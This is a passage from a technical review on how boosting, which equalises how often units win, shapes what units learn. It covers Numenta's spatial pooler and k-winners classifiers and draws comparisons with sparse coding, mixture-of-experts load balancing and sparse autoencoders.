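Cui and colleagues also looked at what individual columns had learned. In one experiment, they used 100 images of 10 by 10 pixels, each with a horizontal and a vertical bar, both five pixels long, at random positions. After learning, each column responded to more than one bar, as they put it, "in order to achieve the target activation frequency of 2%".

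The numbers fit this explanation. A horizontal bar has 60 possible positions, so a bar in any one position appears in 1.7 of the 100 images on average. A column that won for just one bar would often fall short of the two images it needs. In a related experiment, each image contained a single cross made of two five-pixel bars. A cross has only 36 possible positions, so a cross in any one position appears in 2.8 images on average, and a column that wins for just one cross usually reaches the target. The columns trained on these images did develop cross-shaped patterns of connections. Changing the number of columns had little effect on what they learned, which also fits the explanation because the target stays at 2% if the number of winners grows with the layer.

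But the target is only part of the cause. When Cui and colleagues raised the penalty on inactive inputs from 0.02 to 0.05, most columns came to respond to a single bar segment, and they mention no change to boosting. With the larger penalty, a connection tends to survive only if its input is active in more than a third of the column's wins, rather than more than a sixth. A column that won equally often for four separate bars would keep its connections to all four with the smaller penalty, but lose them with the larger one.

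A column can also reach its target by responding to part of one bar instead of combining separate bars. A stretch of four pixels usually fits inside two of the possible bars, so it appears in about 3.3% of the images. Pressure for equal use can therefore push a column towards a more general feature instead of a mixture of unrelated ones. Which happens depends on both the learning rule and boosting.

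On MNIST, after one pass through the 60,000 training images, some columns clearly detected a single digit and others responded to several. The 2% target did not require this mixing, because each digit makes up about 10% of the images and a column could reach 2% by winning for a fifth of the images of one digit. Strokes that several digits share, or the small penalty on inactive inputs, seem more likely causes. Boosting may still have contributed by letting columns win for digits that they matched poorly. Cui and colleagues examined a random sample of columns by eye and describe no comparison with boosting off, so its contribution is unclear.

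They do not regard the mixed columns as a fault, because a set of columns encodes each input, so no single column has to identify it. To test this, they merged pairs of inputs and compared the winning columns with those for each original. For the crosses, the overlap was about 42, compared with 6.5 for two random inputs. These are presumably percentages, since only about 20 columns win at a time. If so, the merged input shared nearly half its winners with each original, and half is the most it could share with both if the originals had no winners in common. An observer could therefore recognise both inputs from the whole set of winners, even if single columns had several meanings.

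### Forgetting and oscillation

Equal use has a drawback when the data change. Cui and colleagues trained a spatial pooler until it was stable and then switched to a completely different dataset. Entropy and noise robustness dropped sharply, and many columns did not respond to any of the new inputs. Both measures recovered as the columns formed new connections and later pruned the unnecessary ones, but the spatial pooler forgot the original dataset. Cui and colleagues attribute this to boosting, which encourages the reuse of all columns. Without it, columns that did not respond to the new data could have stayed idle and kept their old connections.

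The same flexibility helps after damage. In another experiment, Cui and colleagues removed 121 of the 1,024 columns, all from the centre of the layer. Neighbouring columns gradually shifted towards the part of the image the lost ones had covered, and coverage partly recovered. The researchers attribute the recovery to the fixed number of winners and the boosting rule, but they did not report the same test without boosting.

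Codes can also change when the data stay the same. In rhyolight's forum thread *How boosting changes the SP representation*, which discusses an older version of the algorithm, turning boosting on drastically changed the winners for a while before they returned to something like the earlier code. Another participant pointed out that boosting causes trouble when there are too few distinct inputs. With 25 inputs and 40 winners for each, at most 1,000 of the 2,048 columns are needed. The other 1,048 or more don't win at first, so their boost factors rise until they displace columns that have already learned the inputs.

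In this case no fixed code can satisfy the rule. A column that always wins for one of the 25 inputs wins 4% of the time, twice the 2% target. To meet the target, it would have to win on only half of that input's appearances, with another column winning on the rest. A fixed code that uses every column needs at least 52 distinct inputs, and more if similar inputs must share winners.

*Spatial Pooling*, a set of Numenta's notes on its software, describes this problem as a "perpetual oscillation" in which different columns keep learning the same inputs. An early remedy made a column win whenever nearly all of its connected inputs were active. According to *Spatial Pooling*, such a shortage of inputs occurs only in artificial data. When Paul_Lamb asked about a short melody with only three different notes, Cui replied that stable codes mattered more in that case and that boosting should be off.

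### Boosting only at the start

Dobric, Pech and colleagues (2021) measured this instability and tried to fix it in *Improved HTM Spatial Pooler with Homeostatic Plasticity Control*. They trained 2,048 columns, with 40 winners at a time, on 100 numbers, each encoded as 200 bits with 15 active. The spatial pooler usually learned a number in two or three iterations. In one example, the code then stayed the same for about 200 iterations before changing. During a run of more than 25,000 iterations, the code kept alternating between stable and unstable periods, and at times none of the winners remained from one iteration to the next.

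Consecutive numbers in this test shared about 13 of their 15 active bits, and the spatial pooler is supposed to give similar inputs similar codes. If it does, the 100 numbers use far fewer than the 2,048 columns and leave many idle, although 100 inputs with 40 winners each could in principle occupy them all. Boosting would then bring the idle columns into use to make column use more equal, which conflicts with keeping the codes of similar inputs similar.

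With boosting off, the codes stayed constant but varied greatly in size. The number 0 activated about 40 columns, the number 6 activated only four, and some inputs activated none. This is odd for an algorithm that picks a fixed number of winners, and it may be due to how Dobric and colleagues switched boosting off. They set the maximum boost to 0, whereas rhyolight set it to 1. In the older rule, the maximum is the boost factor for a column that never wins, so a value of 0 could silence idle columns, while a value of 1 would only leave them unboosted. The result is therefore weak evidence that a spatial pooler needs boosting to produce codes of equal size.

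Dobric and colleagues' solution was to use boosting only in an early "new-born stage". They took the idea from studies suggesting that the corresponding mechanism in one layer of the cortex is active only during early development. A controller switched boosting off after about 300 iterations. The codes then quickly became constant, with about the same number of winners for every input, and generally stayed that way in tests of up to 30,000 iterations. When the early stage was too short, such as 25 iterations, some codes changed again for a while before settling.

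This did not remove all the oscillations. Dobric, Pech and colleagues (2022), in *On the Importance of the Newborn Stage When Learning Patterns*, therefore also stopped strengthening the connections of underused columns after the early stage. In one run, where they counted any change as instability, the spatial pooler became stable at iteration 129 but lost that status at iteration 391, when a single column changed. When they allowed one of an input's 40 winners to change, the pooler counted as stable from iteration 84 onwards. Their tests show that codes can stay stable and evenly sized after boosting ends, but not whether such codes withstand noise or improve predictions.

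Most of this instability may be due to a rule that Numenta had already replaced. Dobric and colleagues list a maximum boost of 10 and a minimum duty cycle among their settings, and both belong to the older rule. Yuwei Cui explained that under that rule, an idle column's boost factor keeps rising until the column wins, then falls back to 1. The column may soon lose again, before it has learned much. Cui replaced the rule partly because of this instability. He also found that on the taxi data, the old rule spread wins across columns hardly better than no boosting. The 2017 study used the newer exponential rule.

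The new exponential rule does not solve the problem of having too few inputs. With β = 100, a column that never wins can displace one that wins for one of 25 inputs, even if the first column's overlap is only 2% as large. The rule makes changes smoother, but it cannot both give every column an equal share of the wins and keep the codes fixed.

### What carries over to the classifiers

Ahmad and Scheinkman's classifiers have plenty of training inputs. Seven images with 100 winners each could occupy all 700 hidden units in the larger MNIST network, and the training set has 60,000 images. Codes stay fixed after training because the weights and duty cycles no longer change. During training, boosting can change the winners for an image, so the next layer has to adjust to the changing code. Reducing β over time, as in Numenta's later MNIST model, mostly limits these changes to the early epochs,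 much like the new-born stage.

Idle units may also be less common in the classifiers. In the spatial pooler, every win strengthens the column's match to the current input, whether or not that is useful. In a classifier, gradient descent can lower a winning unit's sum if the unit's output supports the wrong class. The many unused columns in the taxi test are therefore a poor guide to how many units a classifier would leave idle without boosting.

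The boosting is also weaker. For a unit that never wins, the 700-unit layer would need β = 14 to give the same boost factor as β = 100 in the spatial pooler. The 2017 study makes it plausible that strong boosting leads units to win nearly equally often, but Ahmad and Scheinkman need this to hold for β between 1.0 and 1.5, a range the study did not test.

Learning the connections seems to matter more for noise robustness than boosting does. This agrees with Babadi and Sompolinsky's theoretical comparison of random and learned weights. Boosting could still help indirectly in a classifier by giving more units a chance to learn, but none of the spatial pooler experiments tests this.

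Weak boosting should also make units less likely to combine features. In the bars experiment, a column that responded to only one bar would win for about 1.7% of the images, slightly below the target. With β = 100, this shortfall would raise its boost factor to about 1.4, which could be enough to make it win for other bars. With β = 1.5, the factor would be only 1.005, so the column could keep responding to one bar and stay below the target.

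## What units represent in other networks that equalise use

One search of arXiv found no study comparing what individual units respond to in k-winners classifiers trained with and without boosting. The remaining evidence on what boosting does to units is indirect and comes from networks that share only part of Numenta's design.

### Two k-winners networks trained by gradient descent

The rule closest to Numenta's is in a model of insect vision from *A neuromorphic model of the insect visual system for natural image processing* (Hines, Nordström and Barron, 2026). The model passes images through convolutional layers based on the stages of an insect's visual system. Its last layer has 1,024 units that stand for Kenyon cells, which insects need for visual learning. Each unit connects to a fixed random selection of inputs, as in Numenta's sparse layers, and about 5% of the units are active for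 any image.

The layer keeps a running average μ of how often each unit is active and computes a threshold from it:

θ = 1 + 2 · max(0, μ − ρ)

Here ρ is the target. The layer divides each unit's activation by θ, picks the units with the largest results and passes on their original activations. Like boosting, the rule therefore affects only which units are selected, and its strength is similar. With a target of 5%, the rule multiplies activations during selection by 0.91 for a unit active 10% of the time and by 0.34 for a unit that is always active. Boosting with β = 1.5 would use factors of 0.93 and 0.24. But θ is never below 1, so a unit that is never active gets no advantage over one on target, while boosting would give it a factor of 1.08.

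The published equations also seem to count a unit as active whenever its activation before the competition is above zero. If the code does the same, the rule evens out how often units have positive activations, but not necessarily how often they win.

Hines and colleagues trained the model without labels to give similar codes to two altered versions of a photograph and different codes to different photographs. In a second version of the model, built from spiking neurons and lacking the k-winners step and threshold rule, they measured how strongly single units preferred one of 17 kinds of flower. This selectivity rose from 14% to 76% with training. They report no test of the first version with the threshold rule switched off. A rule much like weak boosting can evidently work in a network that learns useful codes, but its effect on the units is unknown.

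Ferrao, Pepper and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Ablating Transformers*, inspected units, but in networks with no rule for equal use. They trained small language models of about 3 million parameters on simple children's stories. Extra gating weights, trained with the rest of the model, rank the units and attention heads for each input, and only the top k stay on. The model computes its output both with and without this restriction, and training reduces the sum of the two errors. Removing the gates after training leaves an ordinary transformer.

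They compared eight such models (k from 1 to 8) with an ordinary one. One measure was the size of the circuit, the set of connections a model uses to identify who receives an object in a sentence. Another used a sparse autoencoder trained on each model's activations. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts the next token (a word or part of one), so lower is better.

| Measure | Ordinary model | Eight k-winners models |
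|---|---|---|
| Connections in the circuit | 79 | 30–70 |
| Autoencoder units active at a time | 7.22 | 4.01–5.48 |
| Model behaviour the autoencoder preserves (0 to 1) | 0.63 | 0.65–0.72 |
| Perplexity | 5.73 | 6.47–6.97 |

For one of the eight models, a larger language model also wrote a description of each unit and used it to predict the unit's activity. The predictions correlated with the real activity at 0.46 on average, compared with 0.41 for the ordinary model. In a separate analysis, units in the last four layers responded to three to six kinds of token, compared with seven or eight in the ordinary model. There was no such reduction in the first four layers.

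These results suggest that the units are more specific, though the gain in the description scores is small. Perplexity rose by 13 to 22%, which may partly explain why the circuits are smaller. The method keeps a connection only if interfering with it changes the model's output by more than a fixed amount, so a model that does the task worse could appear to have a simpler circuit. Results also did not improve steadily as k fell. When each layer chose its own winners, the circuit had 36, 30, 54 and 36 connections for k = 8, 4, 2 and 1.

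Ferrao and colleagues also conclude that their models became less sparse, because the L1 norm of the weights rose from 0.44 to between 0.62 and 0.76. The L1 norm is a poor measure of how many units are active, because it adds up the absolute values of the weights and so rises when weights grow, even if just as many of them are zero.

The study suggests that competition can make units more specific without a rule that equalises wins. It provides little evidence on whether a k-winners layer needs such a rule, because the unrestricted output in the study gives every unit an error signal, whereas a unit that never wins in Ahmad and Scheinkman's layers learns nothing.

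### Image features with and without homeostasis

Models of how the visual cortex learns provide the comparison that both of these networks lack. In sparse coding, a program describes an image patch as a weighted sum of a few filters from a large set, then adjusts the chosen filters to reduce the error. *Role of homeostasis in learning sparse representations* (Perrinet, 2010) used matching pursuit, which picks the filter that best matches the patch, subtracts its contribution and repeats this on the remainder. As in a k-winners layer, filters that learn early can crowd out the others.

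To correct this, Perrinet ranked each filter's response against that filter's own past responses. A response in the top 1% for one filter is chosen over a response in the top 5% for another, even if the second is larger. The program then records the winner's original response, so the rule, like boosting, affects only which filter is selected. It equalises use more thoroughly than boosting because it corrects for the whole distribution of a filter's responses, not just its win rate.

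He trained 324 filters on 16-by-16-pixel patches of natural images. With homeostasis, they became edge detectors. Without it, some filters covered more of the patch and others responded to fine, repetitive texture. He then used the same method to code new patches with each set, and the filters learned without homeostasis gave slightly larger errors. The difference was much greater when a decoder had to estimate each response from its rank alone. But this second test favours filters with similar response distributions, which homeostasis is designed to produce.

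Perrinet explains that homeostasis gives the textural filters more chances to learn, and that they then become more specific. In the spatial pooler's bars experiment, equal use made columns less specific, because they combined separate bars to reach their target. The difference is probably due to the images. Edges in photographs vary continuously in position and angle, so a filter can win more or less often by shifting slightly. A column that detects a bar in one fixed place can win more often only by also responding to something else.

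By the end of training, the homeostatic correction was nearly the same for every filter, and coding worked just as well without it. Homeostasis mattered while the filters were learning, which agrees with the spatial pooler tests that used boosting only in an early stage.

Perrinet (2019), in *An Adaptive Homeostatic Algorithm for the Unsupervised Learning of Visual Features*, compared this rule with simpler ones, using 676 filters, of which 21 were active for each patch. One of the simpler rules comes very close to boosting. It keeps a running average p of how often each filter is active and multiplies the filter's response, for selection only, by

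gain = log(1/p) / log(1/p₀)

where p₀ is the target, here 21/676 or 3.1%. The gain is 1 on target, higher below it and lower above it. It is much stronger than the boosting in Numenta's classifiers and weaker than that in the spatial pooler:

| Win rate | Perrinet's gain | Boosting, β = 1.5 | Boosting, β = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of target | 1.66 | 1.04 | 16 |
| Half of target | 1.20 | 1.02 | 4.7 |
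| Twice the target | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| Ten times the target | 0.34 | 0.66 | 7 × 10⁻¹³ |

This rule did nearly as well as the full correction, but two others did not. One adjusted the gain according to the variance of a filter's responses, and the other barred any filter that had won too often. Perrinet's measure of success penalises differences between the filters' response distributions, so it favours rules that equalise use. Coding accuracy varied little between the rules, but the filters changed, becoming a more uniform set of edge detectors.

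He also applied the simple rule to a convolutional layer with 20 filters, trained on photographs of faces. The filters' win rates converged with the rule and stayed uneven without it. He did not test classification.

These two studies are the closest that the evidence on single units comes to a comparison of boosting on and off. They suggest that moderately strong equalisation can improve poorly trained units without making the others less specific, at least for small patches of natural images. They are weaker evidence about the classifiers, because Perrinet's filters learn to reconstruct the image without labels, and because matching pursuit keeps near-copies of a filter from winning together, which a k-winners layer does not.

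### Experts in language models

Many large language models contain a similar competition, and researchers have measured it in more detail. In a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores a set of subnetworks, called experts, for each token and sends the token to the few with the highest scores. Without a correction, a few experts can end up with most of the tokens. This slows the computation, because experts often run on separate chips and the other chips sit idle until the busiest one finishes.

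The older remedy is a load-balancing loss, which penalises the router during training for sending too many tokens to the same experts. Wang, Gao and colleagues (2024), in *Auxiliary-Loss-Free Load Balancing Strategy for Mixture-of-Experts*, replaced it with a bias for each expert. The router adds the bias to the expert's score when choosing winners, but weights the winners' outputs by their original scores. After each batch, the bias rises by a fixed step if the expert received fewer tokens than average and falls by the same step if it received more. Boosting likewise affects which units win but not the values they output.

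In a model with 1 billion parameters, the busiest expert received 72% more than an equal share of tokens with the loss and only 4% more with the bias. Perplexity also improved slightly, from 9.56 to 9.50. Wang and colleagues then tried multiplying the scores by the bias, which is even closer to boosting. The load was about as even, and perplexity was between 9.52 and 9.54.

The bias differs from boosting mainly in that it adds up past errors, as Hou and Yurtsever (2026) point out in *Rethinking MoE Load Balancing as Feedback Control*. The bias of an expert that receives no tokens therefore keeps growing until the expert wins. A correction proportional to the current error would stay constant for such an expert and might never be large enough. Boosting is a proportional correction, apart from the averaging in the duty cycle. In Numenta's 700-unit layer with β = 1.5, a silent unit's boost factor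 stays at 1.24 however long the unit has been silent. Mixture-of-experts models therefore show the effects of nearly equal use, which weak boosting may not achieve.

Hou and Yurtsever measured how much specialisation experts lose when they are used nearly equally. They continued training OLMoE, an open model that has 64 experts in each of its 16 layers and picks eight per token, either on computer code alone or on a mixture of six other kinds of text. They then calculated how much information the choice of expert gives about which of the seven kinds a token comes from. The maximum is 1.95, and the original model scored 0.141. They tested the loss, Wang and colleagues' bias, and a bias of their own that changes in proportion to the error instead of by a fixed step.

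| Balancing method | Mixed text: busiest expert's excess load | Mixed text: information | Code only: busiest expert's excess load | Code only: information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91% | 0.146 | 579% | 0.137 |
| Load-balancing loss | 88% | 0.135 | 429% | 0.110 |
| Fixed-step bias | 34% | 0.145 | 46% | 0.074 |
| Fixed-step bias, removed after training | 87% | 0.147 | 414% | 0.110 |
| Proportional-step bias | 7% | 0.145 | 11% | 0.074 |
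| Proportional-step bias, removed after training | 88% | 0.147 | 414% | 0.111 |

On mixed text, either bias evened out the load with almost no loss of information. On code alone, each bias removed 46% of the information. Without balancing, the busiest expert in a layer processed about 85% of the code tokens on average, and equal use spread this work over all 64 experts. Equal use also spread out the most common feature in the ten-unit example.

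Setting the biases to zero after training restored more than half of the lost information, so the router had kept much of its ability to tell the domains apart. Predictions improved too. For the fixed-step bias, perplexity fell from 7.36 to 7.17 on the mixed text and from 2.19 to 2.17 on code. The experts worked better with the router's unbiased choices, even though they had trained on biased ones. This weakens the argument that Numenta's classifiers should leave boosting on at inference because the next layer has adapted to the boosted winners. Setting the boost factors to 1 after training would be an easy test, though it would change little if β had already faded.

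On code, the load-balancing loss kept more information than the biases did, but it hardly balanced the load. When Hou and Yurtsever made the loss 40 times stronger, the load was still less even than with a bias, and less information remained. The information is also lost entirely through the trained weights, so none of it is recovered when training ends.

### How much data the balance covers

Requiring equal use over a whole dataset constrains a network much less than requiring it within every short stretch of the data. Qiu, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Demons in the Detail*, found that common training software calculates the load-balancing loss separately for each small group of sequences that a chip processes. Such a group often contains text from a single domain, such as code. The router then has to spread that text over all the experts, even if their loads would be equal over the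 full batch.

They widened the span by sharing the counts between chips. In a model with 3.4 billion parameters, widening it from 4 sequences to 512 lowered average perplexity from 8.167 to 8.038. With the bias method, perplexity fell from 8.521 to 8.080. Experts showed clear preferences for particular domains only with the wide span, where many had selection frequencies above 0.2 for mathematics. With the narrow span, no expert exceeded 0.15 for code or mathematics.

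A larger span contains more tokens as well as more varied ones. To separate the two effects, Qiu and colleagues calculated the loss from a random sample of the full batch, no larger than one chip's group. Perplexity was 8.041, almost as low as with the full batch, so the improvement came from variety. Weakening the loss at the narrow span helped far less, and the best perplexity it reached was 8.154.

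The effects of strict balancing early in training also persisted. In a run of 100,000 steps, perplexity was 7.383 with a span of 2 sequences throughout and 7.199 with 512. A model that switched from 2 to 512 after only 10,000 steps finished at 7.283, so strict balancing in the first tenth of training removed nearly half of the possible gain. Boosting with a fading β acts mostly in the early epochs, so its effects may also persist after β has faded.

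Falke, Anastassacos and colleagues (2026), in *MoE Routing Testbed*, measured specialisation more directly. They trained small models on Wikipedia articles in eight languages with different scripts, including Thai, Hebrew and Korean. Each model had 32 experts and routed each token to four of them, so every language could have four experts to itself. For each expert, they calculated the share of its tokens that came from its most common language, leaving out tokens, such as digits, that occur in all eight languages. This share ranges from 12.5% for an expert used equally for all the languages to 100% for an expert used for only one.

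Across 98 configurations, when balancing was done within single sequences, models could use their experts more evenly only by specialising them less. With wider spans, models could have much more of both. Four balancing methods gave similar results when the span was wide enough. The benefit also appeared in models with 9.6 billion parameters, where a wider span lowered prediction error although the experts' loads were equally even.

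Falke and colleagues made the eight languages equally common so that balance would not conflict with specialisation. Their results therefore don't show what happens when one language supplies half of the text. Comparisons between other models also need care, because *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) distinguishes five possible spans, three of which are often called "global load balancing".

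Boosting equalises use over a large number of images by these standards. By default, Numenta's code averages a unit's duty cycle over roughly the last 1,000 images, and 1,000 random MNIST images include about 100 of each digit. A hidden unit can win for every 7 in a batch and for nothing else without exceeding its target. The harm that Qiu and colleagues found should therefore not arise unless the network receives the digits in long runs of one class, when boosting would make units trained on one digit more likely to win for the next.

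These studies measure which tokens reach an expert, and each expert is a network with many units. An expert that receives only Thai text may still contain units that respond to several unrelated things. The results are therefore good evidence about how equal use divides work between parts of a network, but weaker evidence about what single units represent.

### Reviving idle units or equalising all of them

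Sparse autoencoders need specific units more than any of these networks, because they are meant to give each feature of a model's activations its own unit. Some of their units also stop responding during training. Common remedies restart these dead units, or give them an extra error signal so that they learn what the active units fail to reconstruct. Both remedies stop affecting a unit once it responds occasionally, so a unit for a rare feature can keep responding rarely. Boosting instead pushes each unit towards a target level of use, so it also holds back units for common features and keeps favouring units for rare ones.

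A target for equal use suits units that each represent one feature only if the features are about equally common. The autoencoder that Ferrao and colleagues trained on their ordinary model has 2,048 units, of which 7.22 are active at a time on average, so the average unit is active for 0.35% of tokens, or about one in 280. If a sentence in a children's story has 10 to 15 tokens, a unit for full stops would be active about 20 times as often as the average unit, while a unit for a particular animal could be active far less often.

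An average does not show how widely real frequencies vary. Li and colleagues' counts in the text model T5 vary widely among ordinary units, but this only hints that features vary as much, because a unit is not the same as the feature it detects.

Broader categories can be more even. In OLMoE without balancing, the busiest expert took 1.9 times its equal share of the mixed text and 6.8 times its equal share of the code. Making use nearly equal lost almost no information for the mixed text but almost half for the code. Equalising seems to lose more information when use would otherwise be more uneven. MNIST's ten digits are about equally common, so the dataset is a mild test of what boosting does to units.
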